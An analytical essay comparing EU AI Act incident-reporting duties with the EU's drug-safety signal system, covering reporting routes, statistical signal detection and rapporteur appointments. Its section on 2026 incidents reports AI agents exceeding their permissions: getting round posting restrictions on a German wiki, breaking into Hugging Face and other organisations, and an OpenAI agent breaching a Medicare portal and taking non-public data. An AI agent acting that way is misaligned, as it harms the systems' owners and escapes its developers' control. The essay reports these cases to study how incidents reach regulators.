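The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73, published that September, leaves Article 55 aside and treats the two duties as separate. One event can therefore produce two sets of reports. If the hiring tool discriminates because of a flaw in the American company's model, the Munich firm reports to three national authorities, and the American company reports to the AI Office if it finds out. The three authorities' notices to the Commission are the most reliable link between the two sets of reports. The Act's EU database of high-risk systems holds registrations,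 not incident reports.

### Which duties already apply

The duty to report incidents under Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duty before August 2026, so during the spring and early summer of that year, the developer of a new frontier model was legally required to report incidents but could not yet be fined for failing to do so.

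Article 73 formally applies but has no practical effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and legally there are none until the postponed rules take effect. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, accordingly ties the reporting duty to the two dates when those rules take effect, in December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), which invited comments on 26 September 2025, still gave August 2026 as the date the rules would apply. The Act required the guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Latvian guide still lists it as a draft.

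Older systems may stay exempt for much longer. Under Article 111 in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, a high-risk system that went on the market before the rules apply falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. If the Munich firm starts selling its tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design, the firm may never have to report an incident. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Drug companies, by contrast, must report side effects even of medicines that have been on sale for half a century.

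Article 2(8) leaves another gap. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is hard to say whether this exemption covers an AI agent that escapes from an internal test and enters another company's network. The developer could argue that the incident was part of internal testing, while the victim could argue that entering its network amounted to real-world conditions. The code calls for signatories to report incidents throughout a model's life, but it cannot extend the Act's scope.

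### When the harm happens in another country

The omnibus added a third route. Under Article 75(1a), the provider of a high-risk system that the AI Office supervises reports incidents to the AI Office instead of national authorities. The office must then promptly pass the relevant information to the market surveillance authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. This duty, too, depends on the postponed high-risk rules.

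Suppose the American company has built the hiring tool itself and has its EU representative in Dublin. The tool rejects applicants in Poland because of their ethnic origin. The company reports this to the AI Office, which informs the Irish authority. Article 75(1a) does not mention the Polish authority. If the Polish employer had bought a similar tool from the Munich firm, that firm would have had to report directly to the Polish authority.

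A few other provisions could help Poland learn of an incident. The new article carries over most of Article 73, including the duty to inform fundamental rights bodies about incidents that concern them. The AI Office would therefore probably have to tell the Polish bodies about a discrimination case, though the text does not specify which country's bodies must be informed. This duty would not help Poland learn of a death or a power cut.

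The AI Office also takes over the duty to act within seven days under the EU's general law on product safety checks. If a system poses a serious risk and the office takes measures that affect several countries, all of them should learn of the case through that law's alert procedure. Under Article 75(1d), the office must notify the Polish authority before it restricts a system on the Polish market or removes it. Both the alert and the notice come only once the office has decided, or is about to decide, that the case is serious enough for action.

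If the Polish authority asks the AI Office to act, Article 75(2a) gives the office four months to answer. But the request must describe the facts, so the authority must already know them. Article 75a(7) requires the office to share information from monitoring by the outside experts it appoints. That will help only if the office has appointed experts to monitor this system and Poland counts as a relevant country.

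The employer is probably Poland's best source of incident reports. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers who identify a serious incident to inform the provider and the relevant market surveillance authorities. Since the AI Office's exclusive competence normally does not cover deployers, an employer in Warsaw has good reason to treat the Polish authority as a relevant one. But an employer may be the last to notice that its software discriminates, and it may be reluctant to report it.

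These provisions only partly close the gap. Poland is most likely to miss the incidents that the AI Office considers minor and files away, which a national authority would need to know about to notice a recurring problem. Informing Ireland makes sense because its authority may have to help with inspections at the company's offices, but that does not justify leaving Poland out. Article 75(1a) does not forbid the AI Office from sending Poland a copy, subject to the usual confidentiality rules, and EudraVigilance has automatically forwarded reports to the country concerned since 2017.

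### Who learned of the 2026 incidents, and when

In 2026, several AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) did things their developers had not allowed. These incidents give a first impression of how reporting works in practice.

The earliest incident to involve a European victim happened in May, when thousands of OpenAI agents visited a German wiki run by and for software developers. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover of a German website* (2026) reports that the agents had permission to read the site but not to post on it. They got around the restrictions and left about 18,000 messages, apparently in search of tips for their task. The incident became public on 4 September. Three days later a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but did not say when, and nobody mentioned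 a German authority.

In the better-known case, OpenAI's agents reportedly broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed a rogue attack by one of its agents in late July, and on 30 July Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes a Commission official who said both companies had separately informed the Commission before going public. The article does not name the target of OpenAI's attack, though the timing suggests it was Hugging Face. It does not mention a national authority.

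Much more is known about the fourth case because the Australian government had to release almost a hundred pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from them. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs.

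OpenAI reported the weakness to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, using an email address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity bodies and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only nine days after the email.

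Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the breach public. He said that nobody was believed to have accessed personal information at that stage (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Hollingworth (*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026) reports that three other government systems may have been compromised and that Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure. Kobie (*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026) reports that officials were furious with the company for taking months to disclose the breach.

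| Incident | Who told whom, and when | Was a national authority told? |
|---|---|---|
| German wiki, May | OpenAI told the Commission, by 7 September at the latest | None mentioned publicly |
| Hugging Face, disclosed in July | OpenAI told the Commission, apparently before its public disclosure | None mentioned publicly |
| Three organisations, disclosed on 30 July | Anthropic told the Commission before its public disclosure | None mentioned publicly |
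| Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September | Yes, the agency that ran the portal, and other Australian bodies nine days later |

The European cases suggest that reporting to a central office works reasonably well. Two companies told the Commission about embarrassing incidents before its enforcement powers took effect, and OpenAI reported the wiki incident even though 18,000 unwanted posts hardly fit the legal definition of a serious incident. But without the dates of the reports, outsiders cannot check whether the companies met the five-day deadline. For drug companies, the EMA's statistics show whether reports arrive on time.

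If OpenAI had applied the code's five-day limit to the Medicare breach, it would have sent a report by 17 August, at least 24 days before it emailed Services Australia. The limit would not have shortened the 54 days between the break-in and the date by which OpenAI had documented it, because the five days start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, even if it could have found out earlier by checking its own records. Drug companies' deadlines also run from awareness, but a patient or doctor can report directly to the authority while the company is still unaware.

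Victims of an AI break-in may also have to report it to national authorities. Under EU data protection law, an organisation must normally tell its data protection authority about a personal data breach within 72 hours of discovering it. EU cybersecurity law requires operators of many important services to send a first warning about a significant incident within 24 hours. A German or French regulator may therefore hear of a break-in before the AI Office does. But victims can only report break-ins they know about, and Services Australia apparently learned that an agent had been inside its portal only from OpenAI's email, 12 weeks later.

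## How authorities find a pattern in the reports

A single report, such as the one about the man in Porto with liver damage, rarely proves that a medicine caused the harm. Viruses, alcohol and other medicines can also damage the liver. Regulators therefore look for reactions that people report unusually often with one medicine. A fixed EU procedure then determines which of these possible links get a full investigation. The AI Act provides for incident reports but has no comparable procedure.

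### From suspicion to recommendation

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) sets out six steps. The type of authorisation determines who carries out the early steps, and PRAC then takes over for all medicines.

| Step | Centrally authorised medicine | Nationally authorised medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: search for unusual reports | EMA, with the PRAC rapporteur | Lead member state |
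| Validation: check that the evidence justifies further analysis | Usually EMA | Usually the lead member state |
| Confirmation: decide whether PRAC should discuss the signal | PRAC rapporteur | Lead member state |
| Prioritisation: decide how urgent it is and which procedure to use | PRAC | PRAC |
| Assessment: weigh all the available data | A rapporteur whom PRAC appoints | A rapporteur whom PRAC appoints |
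| Recommendation | PRAC, with the EMA's main committee endorsing any regulatory action | PRAC, with national authorities taking the measures |

Detection starts with software that summarises the reports statistically. In 2025 it produced 14,555 summaries covering 2,799 active substances, more than half of them monthly, according to the European Medicines Agency. Staff at the agency and the national authorities search these summaries for combinations of a medicine and a reaction that stand out.

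The EMA leads the monitoring of any substance that is in at least one centrally authorised medicine. It therefore leads the monitoring for both boxes of sildenafil in the Madrid pharmacy, although different authorities authorised them. Member states divide the monitoring of substances found only in nationally authorised medicines. For 1,695 of these substances, a lead member state monitors EudraVigilance on behalf of the others. Where a substance has no lead, each country monitors the medicines it has authorised.

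Staff validate a signal by removing duplicate reports and reading the individual cases. They check whether the reaction began at a plausible time, whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking the medicine, and whether it came back when the patient resumed. They also consider other explanations and check whether the leaflet already mentions the reaction.

The rapporteur or lead member state then has 30 days to confirm the signal or explain why not. Confirmation means that the whole committee should look at the signal, not that the medicine caused the harm. If a signal concerns several rapporteurs or lead member states, only one of them needs to confirm it.

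For a centrally authorised medicine, the EMA usually validates the signal and a national expert confirms it, so two institutions look at the evidence early. A lead member state can do both jobs itself. Other national authorities can submit signals they have validated, but the lead decides whether these go to PRAC. If the lead wrongly dismisses a signal, there may be nobody else looking closely at that substance.

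PRAC decides how urgent the signal is by considering, among other things, how severe the reaction is, how many patients take the medicine and whether they have alternatives. It usually gives companies two months to send more data, which it then assesses in about 60 days. It may conclude that routine monitoring is enough, or recommend a new warning, a letter to doctors, a further study or a referral. If an authority thinks the matter can't wait for the next monthly meeting, it uses a rapid alert system to warn the others.

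### Why regulators pool their reports

Suppose EudraVigilance held 100,000 reports, 500 of them about the new medicine from Porto. The reports fall into four groups:

| | Liver damage | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| The new medicine | a = 10 | b = 490 |
| All other medicines | c = 1,000 | d = 98,500 |

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares the odds that a report about the new medicine mentions liver damage with the same odds for all other medicines:

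ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = (10/490) / (1,000/98,500) = 2.01

The odds are about twice as high for the new medicine. With only ten cases, though, this could be chance, so analysts also calculate a 95% interval:

exp(ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))

In this example, the range is 1.07 to 3.77. A common rule, applied to diabetes medicines in *Association between GLP-1 RAs and DPP-4 inhibitors with biliary disorders*, requires at least three reports and a lower limit above 1. The liver damage reports meet both conditions, so they count as a signal.

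Suppose that five countries each keep a fifth of the reports to themselves. Each has 2 reports of liver damage with the new medicine, 98 of other reactions with it, 200 of liver damage with other medicines and 19,700 others. The ratio is still 2.01, but the interval now runs from 0.49 to 8.21. All five miss the signal, although together they hold the same evidence as before.

The interval widens mainly because the term 1/a grows from 0.1 to 0.5. One large country among the five would not help much. With the same proportions, a country would need more than 80% of all the reports to detect the signal on its own, and no EU member state comes close to that share.

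Pooling can also make a serious problem in one country look like a modest problem everywhere. Suppose one of the five countries has 6 of the 10 cases of liver damage and each of the others has 1, perhaps because doctors in that country prescribe a higher dose. The pooled totals and ratio of 2.01 do not change. But the ratio in that country is 6.29, with an interval from 2.72 to 14.5, and its authority could find the signal on its own.

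Regulators can pool the reports first and then also analyse them by country. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), analysing subgroups separately in large international databases found more true adverse reactions with fewer false alarms, and age and region or country were among the most promising ways to divide the reports. Small databases may not benefit, because dividing them leaves too few cases in each group.

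The odds ratio compares reports about one medicine with reports about other medicines. It does not measure risk, because it uses no information on how many people take the medicine. The comparison makes the method fairly robust to under-reporting. If all reactions are equally likely to go unreported, the ratio stays the same and only the confidence interval widens. But if newspapers write about liver damage from one medicine, reports linking the two may rise without any change in the medicine's safety.

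### How well the statistics work

The EMA tested statistical screening on old data in *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), a study led by Yolanda Alvarez. The study used the proportional reporting ratio, which is similar to the odds ratio but compares shares of reports instead of odds. In the example above, this ratio would be 1.99.

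Alvarez and colleagues looked at the reactions that regulators had added to the product information for 191 products between September 2003 and March 2007. Of these reactions, 405 were medically important. The screening would have flagged 217 of them (54%) earlier than regulators did, by an average of almost two and a half years. It would have flagged 79 later and missed 109 during the study period.

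To get these early warnings, regulators would have had to evaluate 1,561 statistical alarms, about seven for each reaction found early. Some of the other alarms may have pointed to real but still unrecognised reactions, so this ratio probably overstates the wasted effort somewhat. The researchers recommended using the statistics alongside older methods, which seems right because the screening missed more than a quarter of the important reactions.

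Later research compared the statistics. According to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, an account of the European research project PROTECT, regulators can choose a statistic mostly for convenience. The threshold for raising an alarm matters more, because a low one finds more reactions earlier but takes more staff time. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes a comparison across databases held by national agencies, international bodies and companies. No method was best in all of them, and alarms became less reliable the longer a medicine had been on the market. An authority therefore has to test its method on its own data, and the AI Office could not simply borrow the EMA's thresholds.

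Careful reading of individual cases is still important. When the EU was vaccinating against COVID-19 in 2021, companies compared the number of illnesses reported after vaccination with the number they would expect in the same population without it. *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*, which gives an industry perspective, reviewed the minutes of PRAC's 2021 meetings. It found that all the vaccine signals began with individual cases that somebody thought needed a closer look, and none came from these comparisons.

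European Medicines Agency staff also examine certain grave reactions that medicines often cause, whatever the statistics show. The agency's *Signal management* guidance describes a list of these "designated medical events", which includes toxic epidermal necrolysis, a severe skin reaction.

### What PRAC does with the signals

Most potential signals that staff at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) review never go to PRAC, the agency's safety committee. The staff reviewed 1,201 in 2025 and had closed 894 by the end of the year. Only 33 reached PRAC. National authorities sent another 27, so they supplied almost half of the committee's 60 signals, even though the EMA runs the database.

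By the end of the year, 26 of the 60 signals had led to new product information. One of these, about the antipsychotic clozapine, also led to a warning letter to doctors. Another signal, about older people who needed hospital treatment after a chikungunya vaccine, had led to a referral. PRAC considered routine monitoring sufficient for 12 signals and was still assessing the other 21. So 27 of the 39 completed cases, or 69%, resulted in some action. This high share suggests that the earlier steps filter out most false alarms, but it doesn't show how many real risks they also filter out.

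The share was similar at the start. PRAC assessed nearly 200 signals from July 2012 to the end of 2014, according to the European Commission's *Pharmacovigilance related activities of Member States and the European Medicines Agency* (2016). About half of the confirmed signals led to new product information and another quarter to other regulatory measures.

PRAC now handles far fewer signals than in 2018, when there were about 114. The number of potential signals that the EMA reviews has also fallen, from 1,888 in 2020. Regulators may have become better at filtering, or older medicines may have fewer unknown risks left to find, but the counts would also fall if regulators were searching less thoroughly.

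If PRAC needs more data, the standard periods between validation and a recommendation add up to five or six months, including up to 30 days for confirmation and some waiting for the next meeting. These are planned times, and difficult cases need several rounds. Of the signals PRAC took up in 2025, 13 were in a follow-up round at the end of the year.

### The companies' part in the search

Companies know their own medicines well, so it seemed sensible to make them search EudraVigilance too. EU rules from 2012 required them to do this and to notify the authorities immediately of any signal they found there and validated. The Commission agreed to try this on selected substances first, starting in February 2018.

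By December 2025 companies had sent 61 separate notices, of which regulators considered 13 valid. Only one became a confirmed signal, which PRAC assessed in 2023. The agency and the member states were already searching the same data, and they probably found most of the signals in it.

The EU changed the rules in August 2025. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026), all companies with medicines on the European market must now monitor EudraVigilance as a supplement to their other safety work. They no longer send separate notices about signals they find in it, but they must still validate signals from any source, describe them in their periodic safety reports and apply for new product information where necessary. If a problem may need urgent action, they must notify the EMA and the national authorities concerned within three working days,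 the limit set in the 2017 guideline.

The pilot only tested whether companies add anything by searching data that regulators already have. AI developers can contribute more than that, because they hold records that no regulator can see. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching billions of its own test and training runs. That search was closer to signal detection than anything the authorities are known to have done with AI incidents so far.

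### What data exist about AI

The Commission will eventually receive most of the official reports, because model developers report to the AI Office and national authorities must pass on the serious incidents they hear about. But the AI Act does not expressly assign anyone to search these reports for patterns. Firms that build products on other companies' models will also file few reports until the duties for high-risk systems apply.

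Public databases of AI incidents already exist. The AI Incident Database is a volunteer project that collects mostly press reports, and the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, runs a similar monitor. By October 2025 the AI Incident Database contained 5,300 reports about 1,200 incidents. EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected drug side effects, receives almost as many reports on an average day, about 4,800.

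Numbers of incidents mean little without figures on use. If incidents double while use triples, the technology has become safer per use. Drug companies must include sales volumes in their periodic safety reports, along with any prescription figures they have. The AI Act does not oblige developers to publish how many requests their models handle or for what purposes. Large online services publish numbers of users, which don't distinguish someone who asks for a recipe from someone who leaves an agent running all night. If anyone can download a model, even its developer doesn't know how much people use it.

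The odds ratio doesn't require usage figures, but it would work badly for frontier models because it needs many different products for comparison, and there are only a handful of these models. If all of them had the same fault equally often, the ratio would be 1 and would not reveal the fault.

Finding a pattern requires stable categories. Medicines regulators code reactions with MedDRA, an international dictionary of medical terms, so that reports in different languages about the same condition are grouped together. AI has no dictionary that all authorities use. One firm might report a fault in a hiring tool as discrimination, another as inaccurate output and a third as a data problem. Reports also need to identify the underlying model and its version, or nobody can connect a fault in the hiring tool with the same fault in a bank's credit scoring.

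### An attempt to borrow from public health

Epidemiologists have long worked with incomplete reports. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to apply epidemiological methods to AI. They proposed sorting each type of incident into one of six phases, according to how common it is, whether it is spreading and whether countermeasures are working. The phases begin with no recorded incidents, followed by rare cases, rapid growth, a persistent problem with or without effective controls (counted as two phases), and rare cases under control. Regulators could then concentrate on harms that are growing quickly or are not under control.

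To find the phase, the researchers adjusted incident counts for late reporting, amount of use and media attention. They then used statistical models to look for lasting changes.

Self-driving cars offered a good test because California requires companies trialling them to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. The researchers compared these records with the AI Incident Database, which contained 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025. Monthly counts from the two sources were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, or 0.20 after allowing for delays. The sources indicated the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The official record showed five abrupt changes, only two of which appeared in the press-based data.

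These results are more credible because they reflect badly on the database, which one of the researchers, Sean McGregor, founded. The exact figures may be off, since the paper counts 85 months in a comparison period whose stated dates span only 74. But the difference between the two sources is so large that this hardly affects the conclusion that an authority relying on news reports would have had a poor idea of how often these cars crashed.

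The researchers conclude that experts should determine the phase, using the statistics as one source among several. They demonstrate this by reading the incident reports themselves and identifying when the companies Waymo and Cruise began or ended important operations in California. This is a weak test because the companies' history was already well known. A better test would give independent experts only the incident reports and compare their conclusions with the official record.

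There is no official record of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), so Abraham and colleagues estimated their use from the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. After their corrections, the level of incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, whereas the uncorrected numbers rose sharply only in 2023. This finding held up when they varied their assumptions, but the label produced by their six-phase rules did not. Those rules classified the problem as under control, and the researchers overruled this because they saw no evidence that any measure had reduced it structurally.

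One paper recommends that the EU extend Article 73 of the AI Act to all types of incidents, with common categories and legal protection for companies that disclose near misses. More reports would help, but the paper's test suggests that usage figures matter at least as much. California's regulators could calculate a collision rate for self-driving cars only because they also knew the mileage.

### The scientific panel's alerts

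The AI Act's closest equivalent to a confirmed signal is the qualified alert, a warning about a model from the scientific panel to the AI Office. Article 90 requires an alert to describe the relevant facts and name a contact at the developer. The Commission must inform the AI Board before using its powers to look into the matter.

A PRAC rapporteur routinely has to decide within 30 days whether to confirm a drug safety signal, and must justify a refusal. A confirmed signal automatically goes on the committee's agenda. For AI, the scientific panel can choose whether to send an alert. It has no deadline and need not explain a decision not to send one, and the Commission need not act on an alert.

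The panel also starts with less information than rapporteurs and national authorities, who can read the full case reports in EudraVigilance. The AI Act gives the panel no automatic access to incident reports, though the panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer. Its experts may know more than officials about how the models work, so they could well recognise a danger before it causes any incidents, but they are less likely to notice similar complaints spread across many different products.

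National authorities cannot send qualified alerts. They can ask the Commission to act, and under Article 89 firms that build on a model can complain that its developer has broken the rules. But an authority with three puzzling incidents may not know whether the model is at fault, let alone whether anyone has broken a rule. In the medicines system, it could submit the incidents as a possible signal and let others look for more cases. National authorities supply almost half of PRAC's signals, so the lack of a similar route for AI is a significant gap.

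The public record does not make clear whether the panel has issued any alerts. Article 90 does not require anyone to publish them, whereas the EMA publishes PRAC's agendas and its recommendations on signals.

### When one incident is enough

Medicines regulators need statistics mainly because they usually can't observe the cause. The man in Porto, for example, might have developed liver damage anyway. With AI, there is often a record of what happened. OpenAI's own logs showed that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal, so no comparison group was needed to establish that. An authority can reasonably act on a single such incident if the potential harm is serious.

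With the hiring tool, however, one rejection proves nothing about discrimination, because the applicant may have been less qualified than the others. An authority would have to compare how the tool treats similar applicants of different ethnic origin. It might not need many incident reports to do so, because one large employer's records could contain thousands of applications.

Investigators can also repeat an AI incident more safely than doctors can repeat a drug reaction. Giving a patient a suspect medicine again may provide strong evidence, but it can be dangerous. A developer that has kept the same version of the model and can recreate the conditions can run the task a thousand times in a closed environment. If the failure recurs, there is little doubt that the model can cause it.

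If a reported failure doesn't recur in testing, the model may still be at fault. After a thousand runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), which would mean many failures in a heavily used service.

One incident also can't show how common a problem is or whether other models share it. There are so few frontier developers that, after a serious break-in, the AI Office could easily write to all of them and ask them to search their logs for similar behaviour, without waiting for more victims to come forward.

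## How one national authority assesses a medicine for all the others

A company's periodic safety report can run to hundreds of pages, and the rapporteur's national authority does most of the reading and writing for the whole EU. If all 27 member states assessed the report separately, they would repeat the same work and might reach different conclusions. In larger cases, a second committee member, the co-rapporteur, also examines the evidence.

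### How a country gets the job

Committee members volunteer for assessments and propose a team to do the work. Under EMA's *Procedural advice on CHMP/CAT/PRAC rapporteur/co-rapporteur appointment principles* (2025), the committee's chair makes the final choice. The chair compares the teams' expertise, experience and ability to deliver on time, as well as their authorities' quality controls. The chair considers how evenly work is spread among countries only when two teams are equally good.

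A new medicine on the central route involves three countries from the start. Sweden and Spain, for example, might provide the rapporteur and co-rapporteur for CHMP, the main EMA committee that advises on whether to authorise human medicines. A third country, such as the Netherlands, would provide the rapporteur for PRAC, the EMA's safety committee, and lead the safety work. Sweden would also provide the PRAC co-rapporteur, because its staff already know the trial data.

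The same PRAC rapporteur normally follows a medicine throughout its life, and usually its centrally authorised generics too. When periodic reports cover both centrally and nationally authorised versions of a substance, the rapporteur of the first centrally authorised product has priority for assessing them. One team would therefore normally assess the reports on both boxes of sildenafil in the Madrid pharmacy. If all the versions have national authorisations, the member states' coordination group chooses a lead country.

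Any PRAC member can offer to lead a safety referral on nationally authorised medicines, and if nobody volunteers, the chair proposes someone. When countries disagree about approving a medicine under mutual recognition, CHMP takes its rapporteur from the country that wrote the assessment and its co-rapporteur from one that objected.

### From the first draft to the vote

Suppose the Dutch member is the rapporteur for the new medicine from Porto, and the company submits a periodic safety report. The Dutch team has 60 days to write its assessment. The company and the other PRAC members then have 30 days to comment. The Portuguese member could ask, for example, why the draft includes so little about liver damage. The rapporteur then has 15 days to revise the draft before the committee's next meeting.

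The rapporteur may meet the company, but EMA's *Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee Rules of Procedure* (2021) require minutes of the meeting to go to the committee. Other members should avoid contact with the company until the committee has adopted its recommendation. Without this rule, a company could lobby every voting member separately.

PRAC has 35 voting members when every seat is filled. Each member state appoints one, and the Commission appoints six independent experts, one representative of health professionals and one of patients. Members from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway take part without a vote. The chair doesn't vote either, but the chair's country can appoint a new member.

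The committee tries to reach a consensus. If it can't, a recommendation needs the support of more than half of all voting members, which means 18 votes regardless of attendance. At least 24 members must be present or represented. The voting rule guards against hasty decisions, but it also gives an absence the same effect as a vote against action. If exactly 24 members took part and 17 of them wanted to suspend a medicine, the proposal would fail with 71% support. In a referral, PRAC would then recommend keeping the existing position, so a medicine already on sale would remain on sale.

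PRAC publishes the names of members who disagree, along with their reasons, so a doctor can see whether a warning had unanimous support and, if not, what the objections were.

### From a recommendation to a binding decision

CHMP takes over reviews that include a centrally authorised medicine. It can depart from PRAC's recommendation but must explain its scientific grounds for doing so. The Commission then drafts a decision and must explain any departure from the scientific opinion. Member states vote on the draft in a separate committee, and the final decision binds all of them, including those whose experts voted against the recommendation.

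Each member state has a seat in the coordination group, which handles reviews of purely national products. If the group agrees unanimously, the national authorities carry out the measures on a common timetable and the Commission doesn't need to make a decision. If only a majority agrees, the majority's position goes to the Commission for a binding decision, so a single country can delay a measure but can't veto it.

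### Why the other authorities rely on the result

The system works partly because the EMA pays the authorities that do the assessments a share of the fees it collects from companies. Under a 2014 law, companies together paid €19,500 to have a periodic safety report assessed, of which the rapporteur's authority received €13,100. A safety referral on one or two substances cost them €179,000, and about two thirds of that went to the authorities of the rapporteur and co-rapporteur.

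Regulation (EU) 2024/568 replaced these rates on 1 January 2025, bringing the EMA's fees into a single law and tying them more closely to the cost of the work. The payment does not depend on whether the assessment favours the company, but fees provide around 90% of the EMA's budget, so the regulators rely financially on the industry they supervise.

Authorities can use each other's work more easily when they share methods. EMA's *PRAC workplan 2026* (2026) includes plans to revise seven parts of the EU's guidance on drug safety monitoring, help train assessors, and advise member states on preparing safety referrals. The plan depends heavily on a few people, and one committee member contributes to six of its 15 activities.

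Rapporteurs must also be independent. Governments may not give them instructions that conflict with their duties on the committee, and each national authority must monitor the quality and independence of its experts' work. Members declare their financial and other interests every year and again at each meeting. A member with a conflict stays out of the discussion and the vote.

These rules apply to people more than to countries. The appointment criteria do not exclude an authority because the company is based in its country, although a government may care a great deal about a large employer. In at least one prominent case, an authority still raised a concern about a domestic company's medicine. In December 2024 the Danish authority asked PRAC to examine whether semaglutide, the main product of Denmark's Novo Nordisk, could damage the optic nerve. PRAC concluded in June 2025 that it could,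 though very rarely.

The political scientists Thomas Gehring and Sebastian Krapohl tried to explain in 2007 why national authorities cooperate at all. They argued that the EMA largely decides which medicines reach the market, although formally it only advises. The Commission and the governments watch each other, and neither can easily overrule the EMA's scientists without a scientific reason. The study covered the authorisation of new medicines and came out before PRAC existed, but safety decisions have the same basic structure.

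Eva Heims, who compared several EU agencies, found that national regulators contribute willingly when joint work helps them with their own duties. Medicines fit this pattern well, because a country that assesses one substance for everyone gets assessments of many others in return. Madalina Busuioc's work on reputation shows that authorities hold back when cooperation threatens what makes them distinctive. A rapporteur's work carries its country's name and is visible to every other authority, so it can improve the rapporteur's standing. If a central office took the credit for national work, authorities would have less reason to lend it their best people.

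### Uneven workloads and the loss of Britain

The selection criteria tend to concentrate the work in a few authorities. An authority that has written many good assessments has an advantage when it applies for the next one, while a small authority finds it hard to gain experience. To counter this, the EMA strongly encourages teams from several countries, which share the work and the fee.

Brexit showed how much the network depended on one national authority. The British medicines agency had been among its busiest members and had provided PRAC's first chair, June Raine. When Britain decided to leave the EU, the EMA had to find new rapporteurs or co-rapporteurs for more than 370 medicines, an average of about 14 for each of the 27 remaining member states.

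The EMA couldn't give all the British authority's medicines to the next-largest authorities. *Brexit*, a trade news report on the redistribution, says that British co-rapporteur roles in CHMP went to the peer reviewers who had already been checking the assessments. No authority received more than 15 medicines through these transfers. In PRAC, generics went automatically to the rapporteur for the original product. The EMA distributed the other medicines according to expertise and workload, kept products with the same substance together where possible, and gave each authority at most five. If one authority in each remaining country had taken five, they would have covered 135 medicines.

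The network coped because other countries had trained assessors who already worked to the same standards. But the EMA, which had to move from London to Amsterdam in 2019, postponed work on guidelines and other projects to protect its core tasks. Nobody can easily measure whether assessments became less thorough while new teams learned about hundreds of unfamiliar medicines.

Some appointment rules suggest that assessors are still scarce. In March 2025 the EMA began a trial in which certain biosimilars (near-copies of biological medicines) have one CHMP rapporteur instead of a rapporteur and a co-rapporteur. A member state can also delegate its PRAC work to another country, whose member then has two votes. These arrangements save staff time but reduce the number of people who examine the evidence independently.

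### Reviewing one's own earlier decision

An authority may be slow to admit that it was wrong to support a medicine, or wrong to oppose one. The Court of Justice considered the second risk in 2019, in a case about Linoladiol N, a hormone cream made by the German company August Wolff. The German authority had refused to renew the cream's authorisation, was fighting the company in court and had asked for an EU review. CHMP then chose one of that authority's employees to lead the review as rapporteur. The Court annulled the Commission's resulting decision as it applied to the cream. It did not need to find that the rapporteur was actually biased, because the circumstances raised a legitimate doubt about the rapporteur's impartiality.

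The 2025 appointment rules address this problem. Where possible, the rapporteurs for a referral should come from countries that have not already taken a formal decision against the medicine on the same issue and are not in court over it. But the rules count only decisions that harm the medicine's authorisation, such as suspending or refusing it, so an authority that approved the medicine can still lead the review.

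For centrally authorised medicines, the existing PRAC rapporteur and co-rapporteur have priority. In the earlier example, they would be the Dutch and Swedish members. Sweden had led the original assessment for CHMP, so its team would know the medicine well, which helps when time is short. But the team might have to criticise its own work.

Companies get better protection from this kind of bias than patients do. When a company asks PRAC to re-examine its recommendation in certain referrals, the committee must appoint a different rapporteur. No similar rule requires a new one when evidence suggests that a medicine is more dangerous than regulators thought. The French authority's long failure to withdraw the diabetes drug Mediator shows that regulators can do serious harm when they are too loyal to an existing authorisation. Appointing at least one rapporteur from a country with no earlier role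 would be an easy improvement, though it would put further pressure on the countries with spare assessors.

Companies can ask the EMA for advice on their research before they apply for authorisation. The European Ombudsman has examined the risk that a national expert who coordinated this advice will later have to judge research that followed it. Under the revised rules, the coordinator should normally not become a rapporteur for the same medicine. If nobody else has comparable expertise, one of the two rapporteurs, but not both, can be someone who coordinated the advice.

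### What the 2026 reform changes

The European Parliament gave final approval to a large reform of EU medicines law on 25 November 2026. The new regulation and directive enter into force on 23 December, and most provisions apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines.

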